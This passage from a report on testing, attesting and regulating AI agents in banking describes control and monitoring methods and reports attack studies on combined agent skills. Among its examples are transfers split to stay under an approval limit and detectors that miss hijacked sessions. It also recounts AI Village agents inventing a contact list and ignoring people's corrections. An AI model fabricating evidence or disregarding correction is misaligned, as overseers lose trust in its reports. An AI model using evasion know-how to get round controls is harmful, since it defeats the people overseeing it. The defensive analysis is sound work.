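| The agent starts handling payments stopped by sanctions screening | Void | The profile excludes these cases |
| The agent may delegate to a correspondence agent | Void | It has a new route to customers |
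| The vendor replaces the model | Void until retested | The behavioural results belong to the old model |
| A new owner takes over | Void until the new owner signs | Nobody now stands behind the claim, although the test results still hold |
| The case database gets a new version | Partial retest | Saving a note may have new effects |
| A different team takes over approvals | Partial retest | The measured catch rate belongs to the old team |
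| The procedure for mismatched names changes | Partial retest | Some test cases now have different right answers |
| The bank removes a tool | Partial retest | No limit is weaker, but ordinary work may fail |
| The bank changes a password and keeps the same rights | None | The tests depended on the rights, not the password |
| Staff redesign a dashboard that neither the agent nor its reviewers use | None | No line of the profile depends on it |

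Some of the evidence behind a void profile can still be used. After a model update, the bank can keep the result showing that the gateway refuses a payment request sent under the agent's identity, because that test didn't involve the model. It has to remeasure how often the agent attempts forbidden actions and how well the agent recognises the limits of its domain. It should also repeat any test in which a model tried to break out of a sandbox, since a more capable model may succeed where the old one failed. If the agent lacked a credential before the update, it will still lack it afterwards, provided it still has no way to obtain it.

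A team that wants to avoid a retest may be tempted to call its changes harmless. The bank can reduce this problem by requiring at least a partial retest for any unlisted change, unless somebody outside the team records why the change has no effect. Small changes can also add up, so the monthly retest should compare the deployment with the one the bank last tested in full, not with last week's version.

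### Safe parts, unsafe combinations

A change elsewhere can make a profile misleading even though the agent itself stays the same. Suppose the bank lets its agent save working notes to the case file without approval because nobody else relies on them. Another team then deploys an agent that releases held payments once the case file records a confirmed payee. If the first agent records a wrong confirmation, the second can send the payment to the wrong account with no person involved, although neither agent could do this alone.

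Spera's *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can together reach a forbidden result that neither can reach alone. The smallest case has three capabilities, one of which requires the other two. For example, paying the wrong account requires both a false confirmation and the power to release money based on it. If every forbidden result required only one capability, any agent with that capability could reach the result alone, and testing the agents separately would reveal the danger.

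The proof shows that dangerous combinations are possible, but not how common they are. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) looked for them among 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry. Skills are packages of instructions and code that give an agent new abilities. The researchers' software searched each skill for signs of eight capabilities and checked for ten forbidden combinations. For example, an agent that can both read files and send data over a network could leak a file.

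On their own, 651 of the skills matched none of the forbidden combinations. Of the 211,575 pairs these skills form, 47,075 (22.25%) matched at least one forbidden combination when the software pooled the two skills' capabilities.

Most of these matches were false alarms, partly because the software could mistake a passing mention of a network service for the ability to use one. Wang and colleagues sampled 200 matches between a pair and a forbidden combination. Two language models assessed each match, then a person checked it. After weighting for how common each combination was, the researchers estimated that 18.2% of the matches were real risks (95% interval 11% to 27%). That is about 4% of all the pairs, if the matches for any one pair tend to be right or wrong together. The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests, because there was only one human auditor, who saw the models'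 verdicts first.

The study does not establish how many flagged pairs would cause harm in use. Wang and colleagues ran only selected pairs, and they recorded the commands that models issued, not what those commands did. In the main trial, they took 13 pairs that, when combined, could download and run a program, and asked the model directly to do so. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the download command in all 39 trials and the run command in 36. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4 issued neither command in nine comparable trials each. In a later rerun, Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight of nine trials and refused once.

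The installed skills may have had little to do with this. Wang and colleagues gave six models from other developers the same request with different skills installed. The models agreed to it in 11 of 18 trials with a dangerous pair, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair, and 17 of 18 with no skills. A dangerous pair makes an action possible, but it did not make these models more likely to attempt it.

*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) found a large effect from combining skills. It tested whether an agent would pass a target found by one skill to a second skill that could act on it. Attacks never succeeded with the first skill alone and succeeded in 1.4% of runs with the second alone. With both installed, they succeeded in 33.6% of runs under a neutral prompt and 35.9% under an explicit one. The rate exceeded 90% for DeepSeek-V4 and was much lower for some other models. The two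 studies' results probably differ because Wang and colleagues supplied the download address in their request, so the model did not need one skill to find something for the other.

Checking whether information can flow between skills also removes many false alarms. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) presents a method that checks whether the agent can see one skill's output and supply it to the next. The paper found that agents could not carry out most of the combinations flagged by simpler methods, which only match labels. A language model confirmed 612 of the chains that the new method found. In 84 of these (13.7%), a Cisco scanner had labelled every skill safe. Scanning skills one at a time would therefore have flagged at least one skill in most of the chains, but it would not have shown how the skills fit together.

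Wang and colleagues propose a check for whenever somebody installs a skill. If S is the set of skills already installed, s is the new one and f is a forbidden combination, the software raises an alert when:

f ⊆ Cap(S) ∪ Cap(s) and f ⊄ Cap(S)

Cap means the capabilities that a skill or set of skills provides. The alert means that the new skill completes a combination on the check's list. Because the check pools the whole set, it also catches combinations spread over three or more skills, and it took less than a millisecond on the collection tested. Its accuracy depends on its labels and its list of combinations. The bank can improve the labels by reading actual access rights. It should also run the check across all the agents that share a database or message channel, which would have connected the payment-releasing agent to the working notes.

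The bank then has to test the agents together. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting in a sandbox with few agents and few permitted actions, then adding more as confidence grows. Testers should also inject faults where one agent hands work to another. The number of tests grows quickly, because 20 agents form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and each test needs repeating. The agents and the links between them may also change after the test. Removing a link between agents often takes less work than testing it. If the payment-releasing agent accepts confirmations only from a record that no other agent can write to, the bank has far fewer combinations to test.

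### Many profiles on one platform

Agents built on a shared platform can inherit its tested controls. In Hsu and colleagues' scheme, an independent assessor can test the platform once, and software can then generate most of each agent's basic profile from the platform's records. For a bank with thousands of agents, this may be the only affordable approach.

Many profiles can also become false together when agents share a credential template. Suppose a bank has 500 agents with separate credential settings, and each agent's settings have a 1% chance of being wrong. The bank should expect about five false profiles. If all 500 agents use one template with a 1% chance of being wrong, the expected number is still five, but either none of the profiles will be false or all 500 will be. Hsu and colleagues warn that an overly broad credential template could affect every agent at once without appearing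 in any of their individual profiles.

One breach of the platform's limits voids every profile that relies on those limits, so the bank might have to suspend all 500 agents. That would disrupt a lot of work, which gives the bank a strong incentive to call the breach minor. The bank should decide in advance which agents must stop immediately and who will take over their work.

Ordinary updates need a narrower rule, because a platform that changes daily would never have a valid profile if every update voided it. Hsu and colleagues treat any material change to the platform's foundations as voiding everything built on them, but they also require a map of dependencies so that an update affects only the profiles that depend on the changed part. For example, a change to how the platform separates data between sessions affects every profile, whereas a new version of a marketing skill need not affect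 the payment-exceptions agent's profile if that agent cannot use the skill.

The platform's profile covers containment and provides no evidence that any particular agent does its job well. Even the containment claim is hard to test, because one bad session among thousands of agents would refute it. Hsu and colleagues list adversarial testing at this scale as an unsolved problem.

### Drift with unchanged permissions

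An agent's behaviour can change even when its configuration does not. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, even though people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The bank's agent could make a similar mistake if it wrote a wrong explanation in one case and used it as evidence in the next.

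Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose the Agent Viability Framework for this kind of problem. It requires a system to monitor an agent continuously, to predict when the agent will cross a limit, and to make automatic changes only in the direction of tighter restrictions. RiskGate is their software implementation. One of its measures compares the agent's recent mix of actions, p, with a reference mix, q:

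D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ)

D is zero if the two mixes are identical. Suppose 70% of the bank agent's actions used to be reading records, 20% drafting and 10% writing notes, and the mix is now 50%, 20% and 30%. D is then about 0.23 bits, and RiskGate would block the agent's actions at the 0.085-bit threshold used in one of the paper's examples. But if the agent writes its usual number of notes and gets the explanations wrong, D stays at zero. In another of the paper's calculations, an attacker attempts five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination, each just below a $5,000 approval limit. D barely changes, but a separate rule about repeated transfers blocks the fifth.

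RiskGate combines three safety margins into one index, fits a straight line to the index's recent values and estimates when it will reach zero. This estimate can be far too late. In a worked example about lending, the estimate is about 1,200 more decisions, but the agent would cross its fairness limit after about 181, because the two healthy margins keep the index high while the third shrinks. Marín and Chaudhary call the estimate conservative, but overestimating the remaining time is more dangerous than underestimating it. RiskGate also tracks each margin separately, which gives a much better warning in this example.

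Marín and Chaudhary have not measured RiskGate's detection rate, false-alarm rate or speed. Their worked examples use assumed numbers. They also assessed on paper how well the design covers 11 documented agent failures, and rated coverage high for two, partial for eight and low for one. RiskGate is a detailed proposal, so a bank should not count it as a demonstrated control.

The rule about tightening is useful even without the rest of the system. If software automatically removes one of the agent's permissions, the claim that the agent "cannot move funds" remains true, although ordinary work may stop. Software that could restore permissions automatically could undo a tested limit without anyone deciding to.

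### Continuous checks or periodic retests?

If a fault appears at a random moment and the bank finds it at the next retest, the profile will have been false for, on average, half the time between retests. This is about 15 days with monthly retests and half a day with daily ones. But if the bank has 2,000 agents and a full retest takes an engineer four hours, monthly retests would take 8,000 hours a month, or the full-time work of about 50 people, and daily retests would be impractical.

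The bank can automate the easiest and most informative checks and run them daily. Software can read the live access rights, tool list and version numbers, and submit a forbidden test payment under the agent's identity. OpenAI applies the same idea to a harder target by continually attacking its own containment. The bank's checks should produce few false alarms. Most will probably come from legitimate changes that somebody forgot to record, which the bank needs to know about anyway.

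Behaviour takes longer to check, but a small set of cases that have caused trouble before is an efficient first check after a model update. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) ran each multi-step task four times and measured how often agents exceeded their authorisation. Among tasks where this happened at least once, it happened in about 83–86% of runs, so the failures were concentrated in particular tasks. The bank's monthly retest still needs new cases to find new problems.

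Monitoring live sessions for suspicious behaviour can catch what these checks miss, but false alarms are a serious problem. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that examine an agent's tool calls for signs that an attacker has taken control. The share of alerts that are correct, called precision, is:

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

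Here π is the share of sessions that attackers have hijacked, t is the share of hijacked sessions that the detector flags, and f is the share of harmless sessions that it flags. One detector gave a hijacked session a higher score than a harmless one about 88% of the time, but when 2% of sessions were hijacked, only 7.6% of its alerts were correct.

If that detector catches 80% of hijacked sessions, it would raise 16 correct alerts and about 195 false ones in 1,000 sessions containing 20 hijacks. If only one session in 1,000 were hijacked, the bank would get roughly 250 false alerts for each correct one. This problem is easy to miss in published tests, because attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples in the evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed.

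A detector can also go out of date when the agent gets new tools. When fewer than about half of the tool calls involved tools that the detectors had seen in training, their ranking reversed, so the best detector for the old tools could be a poor choice for the new ones. None of the detectors trained on one benchmark did better than chance on another. A new tool should therefore trigger a retest of the detector as well as the agent.

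The response to an alarm should depend on how often that kind of alarm is correct. If a daily check finds an unexplained permission to alter payments, the bank should suspend the profile immediately and investigate afterwards. If a type of alert is wrong 12 times out of 13, the bank should send the session to an analyst and leave the profile in force unless the analyst confirms a problem. If the bank suspended the agent after every such alert, staff would probably switch the detector off within a week.

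## Who can vouch for a profile, and what do regulators require?

When the payment-exceptions agent calls another company's system, that company cannot inspect the bank's credentials or read its approval log. Customers can't either, and a supervisor has time to examine only a few agents closely. They all have to rely on someone else's assurance that the profile is true. How much they can trust that assurance depends on who ran the tests, what the testers had access to, and whether they could report a failure without harming their own interests.

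### Three levels of assurance

Hsu and colleagues use the same form of profile for every agent and grade the evidence behind it.

| Level | Who does what | What the bank can claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Asserted | Software compiles the bank's documents and settings into a profile, and a named owner signs it. Nobody runs the agent. | This is what the bank believes it has deployed |
| 2, Validated | The bank tests the agent in its own environment and signs the inputs, so that somebody can repeat the test | No critical control failed under the conditions the bank tested |
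| 3, Verified | A qualified independent assessor runs the tests and signs its own report | The same, on the word of an outsider |

Level 1 requires little enough work for a bank to cover all its agents, and it can still reveal a conflict between a policy and a credential. The levels measure the strength of the evidence for a profile, not how dangerous the agent is. An agent that can release payments could have a Level 3 profile, provided the profile describes that power accurately.

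The evidence may be stronger for some parts of the claim than for others. A profile therefore records a separate level for the autonomy tier (T), the domain (O), the action classes (A) and the controls (C):

L(P) = (L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C)

The headline level is the lowest of the four. Suppose the bank pays an assessor to test the agent's access rights and its gateway, so the action classes and controls reach Level 3. The bank's own staff test whether the agent stops at the edge of its domain, so that claim reaches Level 2. Nobody has studied the approvals, so the only evidence for the T2 claim is a setting and the owner's signature, which puts it at Level 1. The vector is (1, 2, 3, 3), and the headline is Level 1.

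An average would have given 2.25, making the profile look respectable even though its claim about human approval is untested. More work on the gateway would not raise the headline. But if the bank studies its approval log and seeds the queue with errors, the vector becomes (2, 2, 3, 3) and the headline rises to Level 2.

Using the minimum as the headline also loses a lot of information, because (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 3, 3, 3) get the same headline. A company whose payment system the agent calls probably cares most about actions and controls, so it should read the whole vector.

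Hsu and colleagues keep comparisons between banks separate from the levels. To make these comparisons, an independent assessor runs the agent in a shared environment, using hidden scenarios that change over time. The profile carries a flag with the result, but its level stays the same. The shared environment does not contain the bank's real credentials, so an agent could do very well there and still be able to release payments at the bank.

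### A different tester or a deeper test?

Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 changes only who runs the tests. If the bank's test plan tries only the direct route to the payment system, an assessor who follows that plan will miss the indirect routes too.

Hsu and colleagues cite the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, as one precedent. It has seven assurance levels, from EAL1 (functionally tested) to EAL7 (formally verified design and tested). An outside laboratory evaluates the product at every level. At higher levels, the laboratory examines the design and source code more closely and attacks the product harder.

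A bank could usefully report who tested the agent and how hard they tried to break it. A known weakness of the Common Criteria would carry over to agent profiles. A laboratory evaluates a product against the security claims written for it, so a product can earn a high assurance level for a narrow claim. Evaluations are also slow, and each covers a particular version, which suits a smart card better than an agent whose model changes every few months.

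Feng and colleagues propose a certificate that sets the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer gives an outside body a private copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a written argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The outside body could be a government institute, a non-profit or a company. It runs its own private evaluations, then either issues the certificate or asks the developer to improve the agent or the case. Other developers and agents can read the certificate in the agent's metadata. A change to the agent's tools or environment can invalidate the certificate, and the developer must then renew it.

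Private evaluations have an advantage because developers cannot tune an agent to tests they have never seen. But the certificate covers only the copy the developer submitted. A bank that connects the agent to its own payment system has changed the agent's environment, and Hsu and colleagues do not consider a vendor's certificate enough to classify a deployment.

The proposed method for measuring autonomy, which Feng and colleagues present as an early idea, also has a flaw. The evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no human help. If it reaches the required success rate, it is rated L5. Otherwise the evaluator adds approvals, then advice, and so on until the agent succeeds, and the help it needed determines its level. An agent that stops to wait for approval fails the first round, as it should. An agent that never consults anyone and gets the work wrong also fails, and could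 end up with the same low autonomy level. Evaluators could not tell the two agents apart from the success rate, though they might from the log of human involvement.

### What attestation can establish

A certificate or test report is useful only if the software running today is the same software that was tested. Attestation can show this with a report, often signed with a key held in the hardware. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that uses attestation for agents on rented cloud servers, where the customer does not trust the cloud company.

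Omega relies on measurements. To measure a file, software computes a cryptographic hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. For the bank, the process would run as follows:

1. Before the virtual machine starts, the processor hardware measures a small program, the trusted monitor, that will oversee the rest.
2. The monitor loads the firmware, which loads the platform software. The system measures both and compares them with expected values. If they differ, it stops starting up.
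3. The platform checks a report from the graphics processor that will run the model, and opens an encrypted connection to it.
4. The bank sends a random number. The hardware returns a signed report containing that number, the monitor's measurement, and hashes of the graphics processor's report and of an encryption key. The random number shows that the report is fresh, and the key ties the bank's connection to the machine it is checking.
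5. The bank compares the measurements with the versions it expects. It sends confidential data only if they match.
6. On the first task, Omega measures the agent's code, the model and the agent's policy. After each task it measures the input, the user's policy and the result, and combines everything into a report that the bank can verify.

Omega saves time by reusing earlier measurements of parts that have not changed. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds, so the first task is delayed by about 25 seconds. Attesting a task's input and output adds about 0.2 seconds. Checking a tool call against the policy took about 40 milliseconds, compared with about 1.7 seconds for the model to respond. A bank handling payment exceptions could easily tolerate these delays.

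Bodea and colleagues measured these figures on an incomplete prototype, without the hardware barrier meant to separate agents from the platform or the checked start-up in step 2. They estimate that the barrier would slow a task by at most 0.03%, which is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that all the parts of the design work together.

They also used an automated prover to verify that, under the attestation protocol, the bank accepts the final report only if a genuine Omega machine computed the result using the requested configuration. The proof assumes the hardware's own reports are sound. Omega does not defend against physical attacks or against side channels, which leak secrets through things like timing.

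A report can be valid even if the policy is wrong. In tests with five kinds of attack, about 98% of attempts succeeded without Omega's policies and none succeeded with them. But the researchers wrote those policies for those attacks, and one kind of attack failed only because the policy asked the user to confirm each transfer. Another policy limits an agent to one purchase by counting its calls to a tool named `buy_item`. If somebody misspelled that name in the counting rule, the count would stay at zero and the limit would never take effect. The report would still verify because it would contain the correct hash of the faulty policy.

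Attestation also does not cover every route to a harmful effect. Omega's agents are supposed to have no direct network access, so their messages have to pass through the platform, but the measurements do not cover what happens after that. For example, Omega's report will be the same whether or not the case database emails a customer when a note changes. A credential's rights are stored in the payment system's records, so an administrator can widen them without changing any of the measured hashes. Bodea and colleagues also assume that a component behaves as measured once it has been checked, and do not defend against its later compromise.

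A bank may also be unable to measure the model. Omega measures a model that runs on its own graphics processor, and the tests used models with public weights. A bank that calls a vendor's model over the internet can measure only its own systems, unless the vendor also supplies an attestation.

Within those limits, the assessor can put the tested hashes in its report, and any outsider can later use attestation to check that the same software is running.

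### What makes an assessor independent?

Hsu and colleagues have not settled who counts as a qualified independent assessor. They leave the rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and keeping evidence to a later phase of their programme. Until those rules exist, two Level 3 profiles may have little in common.

SP 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls, is a reasonable starting point. Under its guidance, independent assessors do not assess their own work or have a conflicting interest in the system, but they may come from inside the organisation. By that standard, the bank's internal auditors could assess its gateway, but the firm that installed it could not.

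Internal auditors can be very effective. In the identity-checking system that Guda and colleagues describe, they found the most serious fault, which was that the agent kept applying an old policy. But in the scheme by Hsu and colleagues, tests by internal auditors and tests by the agent's own developers both count as Level 2. The profile records the assessor's role, so a careful reader can tell them apart.

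An outside firm has its own reasons to go easy on the bank. The bank pays it and can hire somebody else next year, and the firm may hope to sell the bank other services. Some simple rules would help:

- The bank's risk committee hires the assessor, and the team that built the agent has no say.
- The assessor sells the bank nothing else and receives the same fee whatever it finds.
- The profile lists every assessment that began in the past year, including any that the bank ended early. Otherwise the bank could keep changing assessors until one passed the agent.

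An assessor's access matters at least as much as who pays for the assessment. Anthropic and Irregular were separate companies, but both believed that their test machines had no internet connection, and neither discovered the mistake. An assessor therefore needs enough access to read the agent's rights directly from the payment system and to submit its own forbidden requests.

Hsu and colleagues leave open whether the assessor should work on site or the bank should send evidence to the assessor. If the bank sends the evidence, it chooses what the assessor sees. Working on site avoids this problem, but the assessor may then need access to live systems, and a firm with powerful credentials at a dozen banks would be an attractive target. Short-lived, read-only credentials and dedicated test accounts would reduce this risk.

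Confidentiality limits what outsiders can check. A bank cannot publish customer records, and if it published its test cases, developers could tune their agents to pass them. Hsu and colleagues suggest a cryptographic commitment, which here could mean publishing a hash of the confidential inputs before the test. A supervisor who later sees the inputs can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody has swapped them. The hash does not show whether the test cases were good, so somebody independent still has to review them. One option Hsu and colleagues raise is a central registry that samples the profiles it receives.

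Even an independent assessor can examine the wrong thing. Accredited outside assessors certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Hsu and colleagues point out that this certification covers the organisation's management system, not the behaviour of any particular agent.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) classifies systems mainly by their use. High-risk uses include scoring people for credit, sorting job applications and marking exams, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Repairing failed payments is not on the Act's list, so the bank's agent would normally not be classed as high-risk, even if somebody replaced its read-only credential with one that could release payments.

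That is defensible for a law concerned with health, safety and fundamental rights, but it means that "not high-risk under the AI Act" is no evidence about what an agent can do. An EU bank also has to follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. The act requires most financial firms to test the systems behind their important functions at least once a year, using independent testers from inside or outside the firm. It sets out no tests specific to AI agents, so the bank itself would have to think of checking the agent's credentials.

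The AI Act sets more requirements for agents in high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets a loan. Some duties fall on the provider, which develops the system, and others on the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own agent is both provider and deployer.

| Duty | What the Act asks for | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Classification (Article 6) | A provider that claims an exemption for a listed use documents its reasons | A document |
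| Risk management (Article 9) | The provider tests the system before sale, against measures and thresholds it has set beforehand | A test |
| Logging (Article 12) | The system can record events automatically | A control that exists |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | People can oversee the system effectively, override it and stop it | A control that exists and, on a strict reading, works |
| Use (Article 26) | The deployer follows the instructions, assigns competent overseers and keeps logs for at least six months | Mostly documents and records |
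| Conformity (Article 43) | For most listed uses, the provider assesses its own system | A self-assessment |

The Act therefore does require testing, but the provider tests a product that the deployer then connects to credentials and databases the provider may never have seen. For most listed uses, an agent could meet all these duties with nothing stronger than Level 2 evidence, which might not cover the deployment.

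Guda and colleagues read the deployer's duty more strictly. They argue that an agent with tools beyond those in its instructions for use is in breach even if nothing has gone wrong, and that a regulated firm must show an auditor that the agent could not have exceeded its mandate. If supervisors adopted this reading, the Act would come close to requiring a demonstrated constraint. But the reading depends on the provider's instructions listing the permitted tools, and a provider that wants to sell to many customers has a reason to keep the list vague.

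None of the duties in the table applies yet. The rules for listed high-risk uses were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for those uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

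In the amending text, the Council of the European Union attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and late national arrangements for assessing conformity. A provider that follows a published harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements that the standard covers. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first such standard for high-risk AI in October 2026. It covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, and the others are still in development. No harmonised standard yet sets out how a provider can show that a person can "effectively" oversee an agent.

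### What bank supervisors require

In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their main guidance on the models banks use, such as those that estimate whether a borrower will repay. The Federal Reserve issued the new version, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, jointly with two other agencies. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The 2011 guidance it replaced said that people with no stake in a model's approval should generally validate it.

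The new guidance does not cover agents, even those that can rewrite customers' records, though it does cover simple statistical models that score loan applicants. The OCC, one of the three agencies and the supervisor of national banks, says generative and agentic AI are out of scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving."

Banks are still supervised on anything the guidance leaves out. According to a passage in American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, their own risk management should determine the controls in those cases. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that agents remain subject to the general expectations for banks, and notes that the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including agents.

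SR 26-2 doesn't specify what evidence a bank needs for an agent. One bank could decide that a policy document is enough while another insists on independent tests, and an examiner would have no agreed standard for telling the first bank that it had done too little. Hsu and colleagues hope their profile will fill this gap. They are right that the gap exists, but a supervisor could start with something much smaller, such as asking for the permissions currently active on each agent's credentials.

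Singapore's approach deals more directly with engineering. In July 2026 its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, and industry partners published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). As Hsu and colleagues describe it, SAFR is a reference model for a system that checks each action before it happens. The system looks at the agent's identity, the authority delegated to it, the institution's controls and the relevant risk thresholds, then decides what to do with the request and records the decision in a log that reveals tampering.

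SAFR thus calls for a working control, not just a document describing one. A bank that followed SAFR faithfully would have an enforcement point, but an old service account could still reach the payment system by another route, so somebody would have to test for that. Hsu and colleagues add that outsiders cannot inspect the limits such a system enforces unless the bank also states them in a form people can examine.

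### Security guidance and standards

The Australian Signals Directorate's 2026 guidance, produced with partners including the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency, tells organisations to keep agents to low-risk tasks. Its advice on controls is sensible but not binding, and organisations don't have to show anyone that they followed it.

The AI Agent Standards Initiative at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has three priorities, according to Hsu and colleagues: security evaluations, agent identity and interoperability, meaning that agents from different makers can work together. A related NIST paper from February 2026 covers how agents identify themselves and obtain authority. Better identity standards would let the payment system identify exactly which agent is calling, but they would not establish that the agent's authority is as narrow as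 described in its profile.

The other project, which NIST proposed in 2025, is a set of control overlays for AI. An overlay adapts the SP 800-53 catalogue to a particular kind of system, and the proposal included overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. This project may be more useful for testing, because US federal agencies already have to use the catalogue and NIST already publishes procedures for assessing its controls. An overlay for agents could therefore give assessors both a list of controls and a way to test them. The proposal does not by itself impose any requirements on private banks.

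### Must an agent's scope be fixed?

The University of California, Berkeley has published a voluntary *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*, which extends NIST's framework for managing AI risk. It is guidance for organisations, not a risk profile of one agent. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* praises the Berkeley document's account of the risks but argues that its controls assume away the problem. If the critique is right, it also counts against any profile that lists permitted actions in advance.

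The critique is right that approval has to come before a consequential action. Berkeley recommends human checkpoints that begin after, for example, a certain number of calls to other software. If the checkpoint comes after the fiftieth call, an agent could release a payment on its third. The critique is also right that a shutdown has to reach sub-agents.

An agent may plan in a continuous and unpredictable way, but each tool call is a separate request that the harness can hold. The critique's claim that agents do not work in discrete steps at which anybody could insert a checkpoint is therefore too strong. Its own remedy, a human approval gate for sensitive actions, depends on the harness being able to hold these requests.

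The main objection in the Stanford Law School critique is that agents choose new tools, request permissions and delegate work in ways nobody specified at the start, so fixed permissions cannot contain them. It proposes instead its author's own catalogue of 48 controls. One blocks any action that is not on a list of allowed actions. Another does a dry run and compares what the agent intends to do with what somebody has approved. Both need somebody outside the agent to define an approved scope. The critique says its controls evaluate each action in real time, which an ordinary permission check also does.

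An agent's plans can change from minute to minute without changing what its credentials allow, so the objection fails against fixed permissions. It does point to a real danger, which arises when the agent can widen its own permissions or when a platform grants whatever the agent requests. If the payment-exceptions agent requests a tool that sends email, the harness should refuse. A person can then decide whether the bank wants an agent that writes to customers. Such an agent would need a new profile.
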